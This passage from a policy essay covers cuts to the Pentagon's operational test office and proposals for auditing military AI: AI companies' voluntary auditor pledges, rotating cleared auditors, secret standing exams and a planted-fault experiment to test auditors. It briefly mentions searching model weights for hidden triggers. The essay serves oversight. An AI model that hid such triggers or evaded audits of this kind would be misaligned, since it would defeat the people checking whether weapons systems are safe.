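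Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, criticised the cuts in a letter published on 12 August, drawing heavily on GAO's findings (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They wrote that staff were handling more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and had lost access to a central store of test data for about two months because a contractor ran it. The office had also lost senior civilians whose rank had put it "on more equal standing" with the military heads of weapon programmes. Warren and Norcross complained that by May 2026 the Pentagon had still given no analysis to justify the cuts.

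The fast-track programmes may matter most for AI. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route were on DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million to oversee more of them. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes and of classified ones. Without such a requirement, the office may never review an AI system that a service buys through a fast-track or classified programme.

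GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts, and such a failure could take years to discover. DOT&E disagrees that it has lost anything essential. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties without holding the post, writes that the office "has maintained its objectivity and independence". The report is dated March, after the legal deadline of 31 January.

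Quade also wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Some of this would help continuous auditing, particularly the plan to build diagnostics into software so that faults appear early. But the office would then be judging more evidence from the supplier. The law keeps the director out of developmental testing, presumably to preserve some independence.

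Congress has pushed back, with mixed results. According to the notes in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a law of 18 December 2025 requires the Secretary to request a budget large enough for the office's duties. It also protects seven test programmes until 30 September 2027, unless the Secretary sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. None of the seven has AI in its name. Lawmakers from both houses warned of "catastrophic failure" of weapons in a statement on defence spending, though ArcaMax notes that the statement isn't legally binding. The Pentagon's request, reported in June 2026, to cut the office's budget by two-thirds is hard to reconcile with the duty to request enough money.

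On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has since archived the reports. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen "operational security". That argument is difficult to follow, because the reports were written for publication and anyone who knew their old addresses could still read them there in mid-August.

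The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which is not yet law, may offer a fix. The 8 December draft has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and a repository for test data.

### The auditors that AI companies will hire

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. By 31 December, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent committee of its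 board review compliance.

On the four tests, this looks a lot like the old system in Gujarat. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Reporting to independent board members would be better than reporting to the managers who sell the model, but those board members are still the company's directors. A large AI company may care more about its reputation than a dye works does, and the auditors may do excellent work. Still, random re-checks by somebody else would cost little and help protect against poor audits.

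None of the dated commitments mentions military use, and the audits will probably cover little of it, because a company's auditor will see at most what the company sees. On classified networks, Anthropic apparently sees very little and OpenAI somewhat more. Palantir isn't among the six companies, so these audits won't cover the Maven Smart System itself.

They could help indirectly. A search for hidden triggers in a model's weights is easier at the company than anywhere else, and a fault in the original model will often carry over to a military copy. The Pentagon could require its suppliers to hand over the full audit reports. (The White House task force that agreed the dates has the Director of National Intelligence as its chair, so a large customer is already at the table.)

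### Knowing the system and being free to criticise it

Insiders know where the old records are, which sensor fails in fog and whom to ask. They hold clearances and can start the same day. But a tester placed in a unit, as Shanahan has suggested, may be less independent because they will need a good performance report from the unit's commander the next year.

Outsiders have less to lose. They also waste their first weeks learning acronyms, and they see what the insiders choose to show them.

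A finding is useful only if someone notices the fault and reports it. As an invented example, suppose that insiders notice 8 in 10 serious faults and report half of those, while outsiders notice 5 in 10 and report nine-tenths. Out of every 10 faults, insiders would then report 4 and outsiders 4.5. Using both groups would bring the total to about 6.7, if their omissions are independent. But if random re-checks made the insiders as candid as the outsiders, the insiders alone would report 7.2, and nobody else would have to repeat the whole audit. Making well-informed people more candid, as happened in Gujarat, can therefore be worth more than replacing them.

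Insiders don't always keep quiet, either. Hawley was working for the Army when he warned about Patriot's automatic mode.

### Rotating auditors and secret exams

In one mixed design, a legislature would employ a pool of auditors with full clearances, pay them from its own budget and assign them to systems by lot. The auditors would change systems about every two years, and for some time after auditing a supplier they couldn't take a job there. A second team would repeat perhaps one audit in ten. The commander would get each finding immediately, since only the commander can stop the system that day. Cleared members of the legislature would get the same text, and the public would get a summary by a fixed date.

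The pool of auditors needn't be enormous. If three auditors spent four weeks a year on each of the Pentagon's 378 known uses of AI, the work would take about 4,500 weeks a year, or 100 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, a tenth of what Hegseth expected to save by shrinking the test office.

The executive grants security clearances and can delay or revoke them, so it could still block auditors without openly refusing them. The legislature would need a legal right to a quick decision on clearances, with reasons. Rotation also moves auditors just as they have learned enough to be useful, which is a reason to stagger the moves so that one member of each team always stays. A yearly visit is too infrequent for a model that changes every month.

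A standing exam works better for that. NIST has run one for face recognition in its present form since 2017. Developers submit their software for free, and NIST tests it on government photographs they never see, then publishes the scores under their names. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups of people as for others. Vendors are unlikely to advertise such a result, but they couldn't stop NIST from publishing it.

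An armed force could do the same with secret images from recent operations, using places where a patrol has confirmed what was there. The software harness that the Pentagon asked industry for in March could score the results. The force could then compare the hash of the version it received with the hash of the version that passed.

Repeated testing on the same images can make a detector look slightly more accurate than it is. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true error rate of 5 percent, and the test has 1,000 images. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will probably score an error rate of about 3.7 percent, and the contractor will advertise that version. The testers can correct for this by retesting it on new images. Who picks the images matters more, because a set chosen by the programme office may leave out difficult conditions such as snow.

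An exam also grades only the software, so a force would still need the rotating auditors to check the staff and the records.

### Which auditors find and report faults

An armed force could compare possible auditors by planting one fault in each of 90 AI systems, with safeguards against anyone acting on the result, and leaving another 30 alone. It would assign each system at random to the unit's own testers, a separate test office or a cleared outside team, and tell half of the teams that someone might repeat their work. The organisers would then read the auditors' private notes as well as their reports. If the notes mention a fault that the report leaves out, that would be evidence of pressure, which the force can cure by changing who appoints and pays the auditors. If the notes don't mention the fault either, that would point to a lack of knowledge or access, and the force would have to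 open its records.

GAO could begin sooner with a rougher comparison. DOT&E's list shrank by 92 programmes between 2024 and 2025. Over the next few years, GAO could count the serious faults that troops report in the programmes that left the list and in similar ones that stayed. DOT&E probably dropped the programmes it considered least risky, so even equal numbers of faults would be a bad sign.
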